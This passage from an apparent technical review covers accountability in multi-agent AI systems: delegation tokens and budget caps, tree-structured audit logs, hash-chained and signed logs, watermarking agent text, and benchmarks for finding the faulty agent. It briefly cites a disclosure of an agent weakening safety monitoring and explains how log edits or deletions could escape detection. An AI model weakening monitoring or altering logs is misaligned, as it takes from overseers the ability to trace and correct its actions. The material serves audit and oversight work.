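The first condition allows total spending of up to n × B. With a €5,000 budget, 20 sub-agents, the number that Claude Code runs at once by default, could together spend €100,000 without any token breaking the rule. The actual limit is higher because creating a child token doesn't cancel the parent's. In the refund case, the orchestrator could have spent another €5,000 with its own token, for a total of €20,000.

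Even these figures hold only if the provider, or some other system, keeps a running total of the payments made with each token. Asor's procedure stores nothing between requests, so on its own it can compare a cap only with the current payment. Under a €5,000 cap, a sub-agent could make a hundred payments of €100 each and spend €10,000.

Asor acknowledges that the token format doesn't limit how many children a parent can have and leaves that limit to the system that issues the tokens. A limit would reduce the damage but not fix the fault, because two children with copied caps could still spend €10,000.

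A simple remedy is to divide the budget. The orchestrator would cap each child token at €1,666, and the token issuer would check that the caps total no more than €5,000 and that the orchestrator could no longer spend the same money itself. The sub-agents could then work without consulting one another. But a fixed division can fail even when there is enough money. If the three groups of customers were due €2,000, €1,500 and €1,000, the total of €4,500 would fit the budget, but the first sub-agent would run out with €334 still to pay while the other two had money left over.

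A shared counter avoids that problem. The provider, or a ledger that the company places in front of it, keeps one balance of €5,000 for the whole task, and every payment reduces it. The provider refuses any refund larger than the remaining balance, whichever sub-agent requests it. The counter has to check the balance and subtract the payment in a single step, or two sub-agents could both see €200 remaining and both spend it.

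In the refund case, a counter would have stopped the payments at or just below €5,000, a little over a third of the €13,500 that was paid out. It would also have recorded what each sub-agent spent and when the budget ran out, though it would not have corrected the inflated refunds.

The counter makes every payment depend on one central record, so the provider can no longer decide from the tokens alone. This seems a minor drawback for payments, because the agent has to contact the provider anyway. A counter is harder to arrange when sub-agents spend through several providers, since no single provider sees the total.

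*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* describes a system called Bounded Agents, which tracks an agent's past actions and budget and can refuse a combination of actions even if each would be acceptable alone. The survey notes that such systems depend on coordinating this shared record, among other things. The standards proposals mostly leave out this kind of tracking. Kumar (2026), in another Internet-Draft on delegation to agents, explicitly excludes payments and budget ledgers because they need their own specifications and security analysis. Under the scheme of Li and colleagues, an orchestrator can create child tokens without contacting the authorization server, so the server cannot detect when the caps add up to too much.

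### Competing drafts and where they stand

*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers six versions of an actor chain for proving the history of a delegation. A company chooses whether to rely on the authorization server's record or require each agent to sign proof of its own step. It also chooses whether a service sees the whole chain, a selected part or only the current actor. A bank, for example, might not want an outside provider to see its internal agents. The receiving agent can also sign an optional acknowledgement that it accepted responsibility for a particular handoff. This feature is unusual among these drafts and could help when two companies dispute who took on a task.

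Every token in a run also carries the same identifier. An investigator who had the tokens of all three payment sub-agents could probably use it to tell that they belonged to the same task. But Prasad and colleagues don't provide a way to find the other two tokens from one of them.

*OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) addresses trust between organisations. A service that receives a nested list of actors normally has to trust that the latest issuer copied the earlier names faithfully. McGuinness proposes that the issuer that adds an actor also sign a separate receipt for it, containing a hash of the previous receipt. Later issuers pass the receipts on unchanged, so a service can check each one against the issuer that made it. The receipts aren't meant to prove what permissions applied at the time. They would be less useful for the copied limit than the records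 of Liu and colleagues, which can at least contain the amount.

| Proposal | Main addition | Who signs the record of a handoff | Expiry of the latest version found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Limits at each handoff, if included | Server, optionally the delegating agent | 8 December 2026 |
| Asor | A check that authority never widens | Not specified after the first token | 28 February 2027 |
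| Prasad and colleagues | A choice of how much to prove and reveal | Server, and in some versions the acting agent | 17 December 2026 |
| McGuinness, on receipts | Separate evidence from each issuer | The issuer that added the actor | 29 October 2026 |

As of 5 December 2026, the draft on receipts and McGuinness's related draft on actor identity had expired, and the other two had less than two weeks left. Expiry alone means little, because authors often let a draft lapse and then post a new version. Prasad and colleagues, for instance, wrote an April version for a different IETF group before publishing the June version for the group that maintains OAuth. None of the four drafts has the "ietf" label in its file name, which would show that a working group had adopted it. A retailer that built its refund system on any of them would be relying on a proposal that could still change or be abandoned.

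Agents may need fewer new standards than this activity suggests. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), written by employees of companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, recommends applying and extending existing standards rather than defining new protocols. This makes sense for the shared payment key, because separate identities and short-lived tokens already exist. Existing standards help less with the copied limit, because RFC 8693 has no rule that compares a child's authority with its parent's or its siblings'.

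NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards could work for agents. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to the programme entry for Galluzzo's November talk, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026), which describes the demonstration as still planned. In November, the project page from NIST's cybersecurity centre (the NCCoE), *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, summarised the comments and invited more. So companies have NIST's advice about shared keys, but not yet a worked example of a delegation tree with proper credentials.

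### What a valid chain leaves out

If the retailer had followed all these proposals, each sub-agent would have had its own identity, every handoff would have had a signed record, and the system would have checked that no token granted more authority than its parent token. An investigator tracing the delegation chain behind any of the payments would find the employee, the orchestrator and one payment sub-agent, all with valid permissions.

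The research sub-agent would not appear in any of those chains, because it gave the orchestrator a list of amounts and gave the payment sub-agents no authority. Yet its choice of an outdated policy tripled the refunds. The tokens record authority passed down from the employee, but the policy reached the orchestrator in a report sent up from the sub-agent. Prasad and colleagues explicitly exclude the safety of such content from their draft, and a signature on the report would have shown only which agent sent it.

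An invalid chain can be just as misleading. If payment sub-agent 3's token had expired a minute before its last refund and the provider had mistakenly let the payment through, the payment would have been unauthorised and an auditor would be right to object. But the expiry would explain none of the overspend, because the customer would have received the same inflated amount a minute earlier with a valid token.

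A valid chain of credentials proves who had permission to act, and if each agent has its own key, it can also help prove who acted. It can't prove what caused the loss, because credentials don't record what the agents read or how they used it.

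## Logs from which the acting agent can be identified

An investigator needs a log to find out what the agents read and what they told one another. The software around the agents writes this log while they work. When 20 sub-agents run at once, their entries are interleaved in the log, so each entry has to show where in the tree of agents it belongs.

### How identifiers rebuild the tree

The usual method comes from web services, where one click can set off requests to dozens of programs. Every log entry contains identifiers for the whole run, its own step, and the parent step that started it. An investigator uses the run identifier to collect all the entries for a task, and can then follow the parent identifiers from any action back to the original request, which has no parent.

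Suppose for simplicity that the retailer owed 150 customers €30 each and, because of the outdated policy, paid each of them €90. Each payment sub-agent then made 50 refunds. For one refund by payment sub-agent 2, the log might contain these entries, all with the same run identifier:

| Step | Parent | Who acted | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | Employee | Asks for refunds of up to €5,000 in all |
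| 2 | 1 | Orchestrator | Starts the task |
| 3 | 2 | Research sub-agent | Starts, with a prompt to work out each refund |
| 4 | 3 | Research sub-agent | Opens the outdated refund policy |
| 5 | 3 | Research sub-agent | Returns a list of refunds totalling €13,500 |
| 6 | 2 | Payment sub-agent 2 | Starts, with a prompt that includes "limit €5,000" |
| 7 | 6 | Payment sub-agent 2 | Refunds €90 to customer 218 |

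Following the parent steps back from step 7 leads to steps 6, 2 and 1. These show which agent set the spending limit, and that the words "in all" were lost between steps 1 and 6.

The path doesn't explain why the refund was €90, because the research sub-agent's steps are on another branch. A parent identifier records only which step started another, but the prompt in step 6 also depended on the list from step 5. Nian and colleagues note in *Auditable Agents* that investigators usually have to infer such dependencies. The retailer could add a fourth identifier for the step that supplied the data, so that step 6 would also point to step 5. Without it, an investigator could probably match the amounts in this small case, but matching would be much less reliable if the research sub-agent had produced several versions of the list.

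*SARC* (Besanson, 2026) proposes an architecture for enforcing rules on agents while they run. It requires the log of a multi-agent task to be a tree rather than a single sequence, with each sub-agent's entries attached at the point where the orchestrator dispatched it. The orchestrator has to include those entries in full, because a summary such as "the agent decided to pay" would hide whether the sub-agent chose the payment or carried out someone else's choice.

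### What an entry should contain

Under SARC, every entry has an attribution record with six fields:

- the call chain, from the original principal to the agent now acting
- the planner, which is the agent that selected the action
- the executor, which is the agent that called the tool
- the tool
- the authority in force, limited to what everyone in the chain may do
- the rules that the system checked for this action, with the outcomes

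With the identifiers and the details of the payment added, the full entry for step 7 might look like this:

```
run          refunds-0417
step         7
parent       6
time         10:22:31
call chain   employee-204 > orchestrator > payment-sub-agent-2
planner      orchestrator
executor     payment-sub-agent-2
tool         payments.refund
authority    refunds up to €5,000
checks       payment within limit: passed
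arguments    customer 218, €90
result       accepted, reference 88213
```

The planner is the orchestrator here because it told the sub-agent which customers to refund and how much to pay. The single field doesn't quite fit this case, because the research sub-agent worked out the amount.

The list of checks would help an investigator with the copied limit. When a sub-agent lacks the information to apply a rule, SARC moves the check up to the nearest agent that has that information. The payment sub-agents each lacked the total, so the check would move to the orchestrator. The investigator would therefore look in the orchestrator's entries for a check of the total before the first payment. If there was none, either the company never declared the rule or the system failed to apply it.

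Besanson also wrote a program that compares a log with the declared rules, and ran it on 50 simulations of a purchasing task with 1,000 orders each. It found no discrepancies, and every action had at least one entry in its call chain. This is a weak test, because a chain can have entries and still be wrong, and the simulated task had no layers of sub-agents.

### The same payment without its parent

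Suppose the software had left out the parent identifiers and the call chains. Step 7 would still show that payment sub-agent 2 refunded €90 to customer 218 and stayed within its limit, and the run identifier would still connect it to the refund task. But the log would no longer answer these questions:

- Did the orchestrator create payment sub-agent 2, or did another sub-agent?
- Which prompt set the €5,000 limit, and which agent wrote it?
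- Did the three payment sub-agents get their limits from one agent with one budget, or from three agents with a budget each?
- If this sub-agent replaced one that had crashed, which one did it replace?

Whether anyone overspent depends on the budgets. If three managers had each approved €5,000, total payments of €13,500 would have been within the limits, and the retailer's only problem would be the outdated policy.

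In a tree this small, an investigator could guess that the orchestrator created every sub-agent, since no other agent delegated anything. Guessing gets harder with each added layer of delegation, and timestamps don't help much when several agents create sub-agents in the same second.

A parent identifier also depends on the entry it points to. If step 6 is missing, the investigator can't follow the identifier in step 7 back to steps 2 and 1. The call chain is less fragile because each entry contains the whole path, so it makes sense to record both. The surrounding software should write them, since an agent's account of who created it could be wrong.

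### What the common format records

Most companies would rather use a common format than design their own. One option is OpenTelemetry, an open-source project whose formats many monitoring tools can read. Its general tracing format calls each step a span and includes identifiers for the run, the span and the parent span. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* adds standard names for creating and invoking an agent, and for details such as the agent's identifier and version.

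| Information | SARC's attribution record | OpenTelemetry |
|---|---|---|
| Path back to the employee | Call chain | Parent spans |
| Agent that chose the action | Planner | No separate field |
| Agent that called the tool | Executor | Agent identifier, name and version |
| Permission in force | Authority | None |
| Rules checked | Checks and outcomes | None |
| Text of the prompt | None | Only if a developer turns it on |

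The two empty rows for OpenTelemetry reflect its intended readers. TinyFish's *the otel genai spec has an implicit reader* argues that OpenTelemetry's fields suit a developer who wants to know which software ran, but not an auditor who wants to know who authorised the agent and under what constraints. A company can add its own fields for authority and checks, but other companies' tools may not recognise them.

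The agent identifier may not distinguish the three payment sub-agents either. OpenTelemetry's example of an agent identifier is one for an agent stored with a provider, and three copies of that agent could presumably share it. The investigator would then have to tell them apart by their spans.

The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that the project moved them to a separate repository in June and had made no official release by 21 August. Developers have been inventing their own labels. In July, for example, the publishing system Drupal began tagging each agent run with the run that called it and a thread shared by parent and sub-agents. These labels give an investigator nearly everything needed to rebuild the tree, but Drupal's *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans* describes them as an undocumented convention and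 reports that no existing tool reads the new one.

### Prompts, privacy and storage

By default, OpenTelemetry does not record the messages a model receives or its standing instructions. This text can be sensitive, since a refund agent's prompts may contain customers' names, addresses and complaints. But the orchestrator also left the words "in all" out of a prompt, so the default log would show that it started three payment sub-agents but not that it gave each of them the whole budget.

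A company can avoid some of this conflict by recording the facts that matter as separate fields, such as the spending limit, the policy version and the number of customers. That works for problems the company anticipated. For the rest, it can keep the full prompts in a restricted store with a shorter retention period, and only a hash of each prompt in the main log. If someone later produces a copy of the prompt, the hash will show whether it is genuine. But once every copy is gone, the company can't recover the prompt from the hash.

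Hashing alone doesn't hide short items such as customer numbers, because anyone with a list of them could hash each one and look for a match. The company would need to add a secret random value before hashing. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed logs can conflict with data protection rules that require companies to collect no more data than they need. They suggest redaction, restricted access and similar measures, but don't establish which of these would leave enough evidence for an audit.

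The storage a log needs depends heavily on how the software saves the text. A model typically receives the whole conversation again at every call. If a sub-agent makes 50 calls and each adds 1,000 tokens, the conversation ends up 50,000 tokens long, but a log that saves the full input each time will hold 1,275,000. Storing each message once and referring to it by its hash avoids most of the repetition. Nian and colleagues also suggest recording only the events that a company's policies cover. This takes even less space, but it might well have excluded the research sub-agent's choice of file, because opening a document doesn't look like a risky action.

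### Five requirements for an audit

Nian and colleagues derive their five requirements from what an auditor has to establish:

| Requirement | Auditor's question | What it means in the refund case |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What happened? | The log has every refund, with the customer, amount and result |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log includes handoffs, retries and approvals |
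| Policy checkability | Did the action comply? | The log has the fields needed to test the €5,000 limit |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was responsible? | Each refund leads back to the employee |
| Evidence integrity | Is the evidence trustworthy? | Nobody can change the log unnoticed |

They argue that an audit needs all five, because a log can lack any one of them and still have the other four. For example, a log could list all 150 refunds but omit the amounts. They therefore separately measure the share of actions that the log records and the share of necessary details that it keeps for each action.

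For lifecycle coverage, Nian and colleagues count both the phases missing from the log and how much activity those phases contained, since a missing phase could be one step or a thousand. However, if the log has no entry for a retry by payment sub-agent 2, either no retry happened or the software didn't record it. They suggest marking the start and end of each phase, but consider the problem unsolved.

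Policy checkability has three possible results: the agents complied, they broke the rule, or nobody can tell from the log. To test the €5,000 limit, an auditor needs the limit, the amount of each refund and the run identifier. With all three, the auditor can calculate that 150 refunds of €90 total €13,500, which breaks the rule. Without the run identifier, the auditor can't separate these refunds from others that the company made that day, so the rule is undecidable however many other details the log contains. The framework covers only rules that software can test, so it wouldn't determine whether the orchestrator should have noticed that the refunds looked too generous.

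The evidence on how much existing software meets the requirements is indirect. Nian and colleagues cite a scan of six well-known open-source agent projects that produced 617 security findings, mostly tools that accept unchecked input from a model. These weaknesses may or may not coincide with gaps in a log. When the researchers ran a later version of the scanner on another project, OpenClaw, it classed 615 of its 680 findings as likely false alarms.

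### Measuring how much of a chain survives

Nian and colleagues define two measures for responsibility attribution. Both start with an action's responsibility chain, ordered from the agent that executed the action back to the original principal. For each refund in the example, the chain consists of the payment sub-agent, the orchestrator and the employee, so its full length is 3. The recovered length is the number of links an investigator can identify, counting from the executor and stopping at the first gap.

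Attribution completeness = actions with the full chain recovered ÷ all relevant actions

Attribution chain depth = sum of the recovered lengths ÷ all relevant actions

If the relevant actions are the 150 refunds, the scores depend on which records survive:

| Surviving records | Attribution completeness | Attribution chain depth |
|---|---|---|
| Full log | 150/150 = 100% | 3 |
| Full log, but no parents or call chains for payment sub-agent 2 | 100/150 = 67% | (100 × 3 + 50 × 1)/150 = 2.33 |
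| No parents or call chains at all | 0/150 = 0% | 1 |
| Payment provider's records only, with a shared key | 0/150 = 0% | 0 |

The score of 0 in the last row understates what the provider knows. The provider can tell that someone used the orchestrator's key, but the count begins with the executor, which the provider can't identify. Average depth is also hard to compare between systems, because a score of 3 means a complete record in this chain of three but only half of one in a chain of six.

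An investigator usually doesn't know the true chain, which is needed to calculate either score, so the measures are better suited to a rehearsal. The retailer could run a refund task with known delegations, delete some of the records and see how many chains its staff can rebuild.

A perfect score, like a valid chain of credentials, still leaves out the research sub-agent. Nian and colleagues partly anticipate this by saying that when several agents produce an outcome together, the auditor should recover the network of agents whose output influenced one another's actions, rather than a single chain. In the refund case, that network would include the link from the research sub-agent's list to the orchestrator. They don't give a formula for scoring such a network, and building the network would require records of data dependencies that most logs lack.

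### Making changes to the log visible

Suppose somebody at the retailer wanted to shift the blame and edited step 6 so that the prompt read "limit €1,666". Payment sub-agent 2 would then appear to have ignored its instructions. Nian and colleagues rank the protection against this sort of change in four levels:

- Level 0 has no protection, and anyone with access can change an entry undetected.
- Level 1 is append-only, so nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no cryptography ties them together.
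- Level 2 links the entries with hashes.
- Level 3 adds digital signatures, so that an outsider can verify the log without relying on the system that produced it.

In a hash-chained log, each entry's hash covers both its own contents and the hash of the entry before it. If H is the hash function,

hashₙ = H(entryₙ, hashₙ₋₁).

Changing the limit in step 6 changes that entry's hash, so it no longer matches the one used for step 7. Anyone who recalculates the hashes will find the mismatch.

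However, a person who controls the whole log can also recalculate every hash after the edit and produce a new chain that looks valid. Signatures prevent this if that person cannot access the private key. Periodically sending the latest hash to an outside party also helps, because a rewritten chain would end in a different value. This also exposes deletions at the end of the log. If someone removed the last ten entries, the remaining ones would still form a valid chain with valid signatures.

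OpenAI's October disclosure of an agent that weakened safety monitoring is a good reason to keep the logging system where agents can't change it. The agents shouldn't have the signing key either.

Signing a log after a dispute begins protects the earlier entries only from later changes. Nian and colleagues point out that somebody may already have altered them. Even a level 3 log can contain an entry that was false when the software wrote it.

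### Aegis and the cost of checking every call

Aegis, by some of the same researchers, shows that this kind of logging can be fast. It intercepts each of a model's tool calls before the call runs, extracts the text, looks for signs of risk and applies the company's rules. It then allows the call, blocks it or holds it for human review. It also writes an entry to a signed, hash-chained log, which puts Aegis at level 3.

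Aegis delayed calls by a median of 8.3 milliseconds in a test of 1,000 calls, and 99% of the delays were 23.1 milliseconds or less. Users would hardly notice, because a language model usually takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a set its developers assembled, and it wrongly flagged six of 500 harmless calls (1.2%). At those rates, the 150 refunds would take a little over a second longer in total, and Aegis would wrongly flag about two of them. The number wrongly flagged could be quite different, though, because Nian and colleagues don't list payments among the kinds of harmless call they tested.

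Aegis's main limitation is that it recorded the immediate executor and the session but not the full delegation chain. An investigator could verify that all 150 entries in the refund case were genuine but could not trace any of them through the full chain, so attribution completeness would be 0% and the average depth 1.

Aegis would probably have allowed the refunds too, since each was valid on its own. Nian and colleagues would like such tools to capture full chains without requiring every agent framework to share one event format, but they don't yet have a method for this. They also acknowledge that all their evidence comes from tools they built, and that they haven't yet fully audited a deployed system.

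### Traces split among companies

The retailer logs its own agents' actions, the payment provider records the payments, and the company that runs the language model may also have a record of what each agent received. If the retailer sends the run and step identifiers with every payment request, and the provider stores them, an investigator can later match the retailer's log to the provider's records without either company opening its whole log to the other.

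A supplier's agent is harder to investigate. If an outside firm had run the research sub-agent, the retailer's log would have the prompt it sent and the list it got back, but the supplier would have the evidence of which policy file the sub-agent opened. Recent versions of the OpenTelemetry conventions distinguish calls to remote agents from calls within the same program (Greptime, 2026), so the log would at least show the investigator that the rest of the branch ran elsewhere.

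SARC's rule that an orchestrator must include its sub-agents' records in full would require the supplier to hand over its trace. The supplier might refuse because the trace contains trade secrets or other customers' data. As a compromise, the supplier could send a hash of its trace with the list of refunds, and show the trace itself to an auditor only if there is a dispute. The supplier could still withhold the trace, but it couldn't rewrite it after learning what had gone wrong. According to Nian and colleagues, the general problem of how several companies can reach a joint verdict without any of them seeing everything is unsolved.

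### Identifying the author from the text alone

Sometimes there is no log, because somebody copied an agent's answer into an email or a report and the records behind it are gone. In *When Only the Final Text Survives*, Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026) propose putting the evidence into the text itself, a method they call implicit execution tracing.

A language model writes one token at a time, scoring every possible next token before choosing one. Under this method, each agent has a secret key that slightly raises some scores and lowers others, in a pattern that depends on the preceding text. The effect on any one word is too small to notice, but over a long passage the agent's choices tend to follow its own pattern.

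An auditor who has all the keys can measure how well each token fits each agent's pattern. If xⱼ(a) is the fit of token j with the pattern of agent a, the score for a stretch of w tokens starting at position t is the average:

f(t, a) = (xₜ(a) + xₜ₊₁(a) + … + xₜ₊w₋₁(a)) ÷ w

The agent with the highest score for a stretch of text is its likely author, and a lasting change in which agent scores highest suggests that another agent took over. Stretches of 64 tokens worked best in the experiments.

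Nian, Cao and colleagues tested the method on conversations among four to six agents, all running a small open model, Llama-3.1-8B. The method attributed 81.8% to 86.7% of the tokens to the right agent. Random guessing would get about 17% to 25%, and two language models that read the text without any keys did little or no better. Two older marking schemes adapted to the same task reached 74% to 84%. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving each agent a mark of any kind.

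*Auditable Agents* also reports that, with all agent names removed, the method kept an "agent-level attribution" of 21.5% to 24.5%, compared with 0% to 4.2% for methods without marks. In the original paper, this figure is the share of failed runs in which a language model, after the method had restored the names, picked the agent that human annotators held responsible for the failure. It does not measure how often the method correctly identified who wrote which words.

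*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) supplied the dataset of failed runs and also calculated how often random guessing would succeed. On the runs that Nian, Cao and colleagues mainly used, a random guess names the responsible agent 29.1% of the time, so the method did worse than chance. Even if the test had covered the whole dataset, which includes runs where guessing is harder, chance would be about 24%. The rival methods scored close to zero mostly because every agent in the stripped logs had the same name, so they had no way to name the right one.

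This doesn't mean that the marks failed, because the score also depends on how well a language model can find the responsible agent. Even with the names intact, the model scored only 33% to 54%. Nian, Cao and colleagues name Llama-3.1-8B as the model that judged the failures, but their figures for intact, unmarked logs are identical to those that Zhang and colleagues published for the stronger GPT-4o. Some of the apparent loss may therefore come from a change of model. The experiments support using the method to identify which agent wrote a passage, but give little reason to trust it to find which agent was at fault.

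The method also requires every agent to mark its text as it writes, so the company must be able to adjust the model's scores, which customers of a hosted model generally can't do. Replacing personal details with placeholders barely affected the results. Translating the text into Chinese and back reduced token accuracy by 5.3%, and heavier rewriting gradually erases the marks. Nian, Cao and colleagues didn't test deliberate removal or forgery.

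In the refund case, the surviving text might be the orchestrator's closing message. The orchestrator wrote all of it, including the part about the payment sub-agents, so the marks would correctly identify the orchestrator as the author but would not show what the sub-agents did. The refund requests would also be of little use, because a customer number and an amount are far shorter than 64 tokens.

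## Finding the faulty agent by reading the record

A full log of the refund task would have about 160 entries, and 150 of them are payments that look correct. Somebody has to read the log and decide which agent went wrong, and researchers have been trying to give that job to language models. In this task, called failure attribution, the model receives the trace of a failed run and has to name one responsible agent and one step as the decisive error.

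The decisive error is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failed run into a success. Zhang and colleagues introduced the definition in May 2025, and Liao, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, write it out formally. Let Z be 1 if a run fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let run(t) be the run that would have followed if the agent had done step t correctly and everything afterwards had unfolded from there. Then the decisive step is

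t* = the smallest t for which Z(run(t)) = 0,

and the responsible agent is the one that took step t*.

The definition ignores harmless mistakes, which is useful because even most of the successful debates that Pitre and colleagues examined contained errors. Because run(t) never happened, a model that only reads the trace has to predict its outcome, though an investigator can check the prediction by running the task again. "Earliest" is only a rule for choosing among corrections that would each have worked.

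The definition also assumes that exactly one agent acts at each step. In a delegation tree, 20 sub-agents may act at once, and a few milliseconds can determine which of their steps came earliest. The refund case avoids this problem because both errors happened before the payment sub-agents started.

### Three ways to read a trace

Zhang and colleagues tried three ways of showing a trace to a model. In the simplest, they gave it the whole trace at once and asked which agent made the decisive error and at which step. In the second, they showed it one step at a time, asked after each whether the decisive error had occurred, and stopped at the first yes. In the third, they asked which half of the trace contained the error, then repeated the question on that half until one step remained, which takes about eight questions for 160 entries.

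Each method has a weakness. A model given the whole trace has the run's outcome but may miss individual steps. A model that stops at the first yes can't account for whether a later agent corrected the mistake. Halving can't recover from a wrong first answer, because the model never returns to the discarded half.

To compare ways of finding the faulty agent, Zhang and colleagues built a benchmark called Who&When from the failure logs of 127 multi-agent systems. Experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in 184 failed runs. Of these, 126 come from teams of agents that software assembled for the task, and they average fewer than 9 steps. The other 58 come from hand-built systems and average about 52 steps.

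The best method in 2025 identified the right agent 53.5% of the time and the right step 14.2% of the time. Identifying the agent is easier because a run has fewer agents than steps, and a model can pick the right agent for the wrong reason. The figure for steps was close to chance, which Liao and colleagues put at 19.1% for the short runs and 4.2% for the long ones.

### Building a graph of dependencies first

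A trace lists steps in the order they happened, so the step that produced a number may be forty entries before the step that used it. Three methods from autumn 2026 therefore have a model work out which steps depended on which before looking for the error.

*Defa* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that treats each step as a point in a graph and draws two kinds of link between steps. Some links follow from how the system works, such as those between a delegation and the sub-agent's work on it, or between a tool request and the tool's reply. A model writes matching rules for these links, and ordinary software applies them. The other links connect a piece of information to the later steps that used it, and the model has to find them by reading the record. The model then marks suspicious steps, follows their sources and effects through the graph, and picks the step where a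 correct alternative was possible and would have prevented the failure.

In one example, the task was to count the films that appear in two top-ten lists. An agent called WebSurfer retrieved a ranking at step 12, an agent called Assistant compared the lists at step 16, and the system answered "five" at step 19. The right answer was six. The graph links the three steps, and the table from step 12 contains the missing film, *Demon Slayer*. Assistant had overlooked it, so the method attributes the error to step 16, as the human experts did.

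In the refund case, such a graph could connect the research sub-agent's list to the payment sub-agents' prompts, a link that the parent identifiers leave out. But that link would be a model's inference, not something the software recorded.

Liao and colleagues' method, EMFA, starts from the step where the failure became visible and traces the information back to its sources. It then works forward and labels where an error entered, which steps carried it and whether any step corrected it. It also looks for loops in which agents repeat themselves without progress. At most four candidates remain, and a model judges whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. The loop search matters most on the short runs, where leaving it out reduced step accuracy from 50.0% to 33.3%.

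*DCFA* (Wang, Wang et al., 2026) has a stricter rule for drawing links. It links step p to step q only if p came first, q would not have happened without p, and p was enough to cause q. A model checks the last two conditions. The rule removes many accidental links, but taken literally it would also miss joint causes, such as the tripled refunds and the copied limits, neither of which was enough on its own to push the retailer's spending past €5,000.

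In one of their cases, the task was to find a missing character in a program written in Unlambda, an obscure language. WebSurfer returned incomplete definitions at step 8, the orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and Assistant made up an answer from them at step 12. In DCFA's analysis, correcting step 8 or step 9 would have helped without fully fixing the result, and the method identified step 12 as the faulty one. Wang and colleagues had to extend their definition for such cases, so that when no single correction would make the run succeed, they choose the step whose correction reduces the failure most.

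They also advise using the method to assist human analysis of failures, not to replace it. That seems right for all three methods, because a model draws many of the links, proposes the suspects and generates the hypothetical corrected runs, and it can be wrong at any of these tasks.

### How accurate the methods are now

Step accuracy on Who&When has roughly tripled since 2025. The table includes two methods that don't build a full graph. *CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) uses simple rules to follow handoffs and repeated details back from the final result, then shows a model mainly the steps that the rules reach. *RECAST* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) feeds the trace to a model, records its internal activations at each step, and trains a small network to recognise the decisive step from those activations, rather than asking the model for an answer.

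| Source | Model | Short runs | Long runs | All runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues, whole trace at once | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 39.7% | 3.4% | 28.3% |
| Luo and colleagues, CoLFA | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 52.4% | 32.8% | 46.2% |
| Wang and colleagues, DCFA | DeepSeek-R1 | 53.2% | 22.4% | 43.5% |
| Liao and colleagues, EMFA | GPT-4o | 50.0% | 32.8% | 44.6% |
| Jin and colleagues, ReCast | Qwen3.5-27B | 45.4% | 33.3% | 41.6% |
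| Deng and colleagues, DeFA | GLM-5.2 | Not given | Not given | 52.7% |

The right agent is still easier to find. DeFA named it in 72.3% of runs and CoLFA in 69.6%.

Small differences between the rows mean little, because the tests used different models and different rules. For example, Luo and colleagues told the model the correct answer to the task, but Liao and colleagues didn't. None of the tests used the strongest models of late 2026, which might do better.

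For a fairer comparison, Luo and colleagues reran ten earlier methods with the same models. With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, DCFA found the right step in 37.5% of runs, using about 107,000 tokens per run. A2P, a single structured prompt, also scored 37.5% but used only about 8,000. On long runs, DCFA led A2P by 31.0% to 20.7%, but the lead disappeared with another model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The graph may therefore help with long runs, but the evidence is weak.

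The results also depend on how close a guess has to be. With GLM-5.2, reading the whole trace at once found the exact step in only 17.9% of Deng and colleagues' tests, but it came within three steps in 68.5%. DeFA did only slightly better, coming within three steps in 71.7%. A near miss may be good enough for an investigator who will read the surrounding entries anyway, but the standard is generous, because three steps either way covers most of a nine-step run.

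The refund log is much longer than that. Luo and colleagues also used the LongRCA benchmark, whose 1,140 runs average 156 steps, about as many as the refund task. The best method found the exact step in only 23.6% of those runs and came within five steps in 36.2%. The refund log would probably be easier than its length suggests, because 150 of its entries are nearly identical. Still, a retailer that relied on such a tool should expect it to pick the wrong step more often than not.

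### Traces with the prompts left in

Who&When records what each agent wrote but not what it received. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, reviewed all 184 of its runs and judged that in at least 21% of them a developer couldn't reliably find the fault. They built a benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs, with every prompt, tool call and agent configuration included. They then removed parts of the record and measured the effect, using a model that could search the trace.

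| Record available | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Without agent configurations and system design | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Without either | 54% | 17% |

Using the full record improved step accuracy by 13 percentage points, a relative gain of 76%. This is a strong reason to log prompts, which OpenTelemetry leaves out by default.

Even with everything recorded, 30% is low, partly because the right answer is debatable. Before Chen and colleagues' experts discussed the cases, their agreement was 0.72 on which agent was at fault and 0.64 on which step, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that picks a defensible step other than the official one gets no credit.

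### Failures that researchers inject on purpose

Researchers can avoid disputes over where a run went wrong by causing the failure themselves. *Who&When Pro* (2026) replays successful runs exactly up to a chosen step, makes the agent err there and lets the run continue, so the location of each error is known. This method produced 12,326 failed runs, including some with images and video.

Accuracy is far higher on these runs. With GLM-5.2, Deng and colleagues' method found the right step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 text runs and the right agent in 85.4% of those with several agents. Jin and colleagues trained ReCast on part of the benchmark, and it found the right step in 91.4% of 1,251 other runs. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026), which uses the benchmark to test a system for improving AI agents, leaves out single-agent runs because methods already find nearly all of the errors in them.

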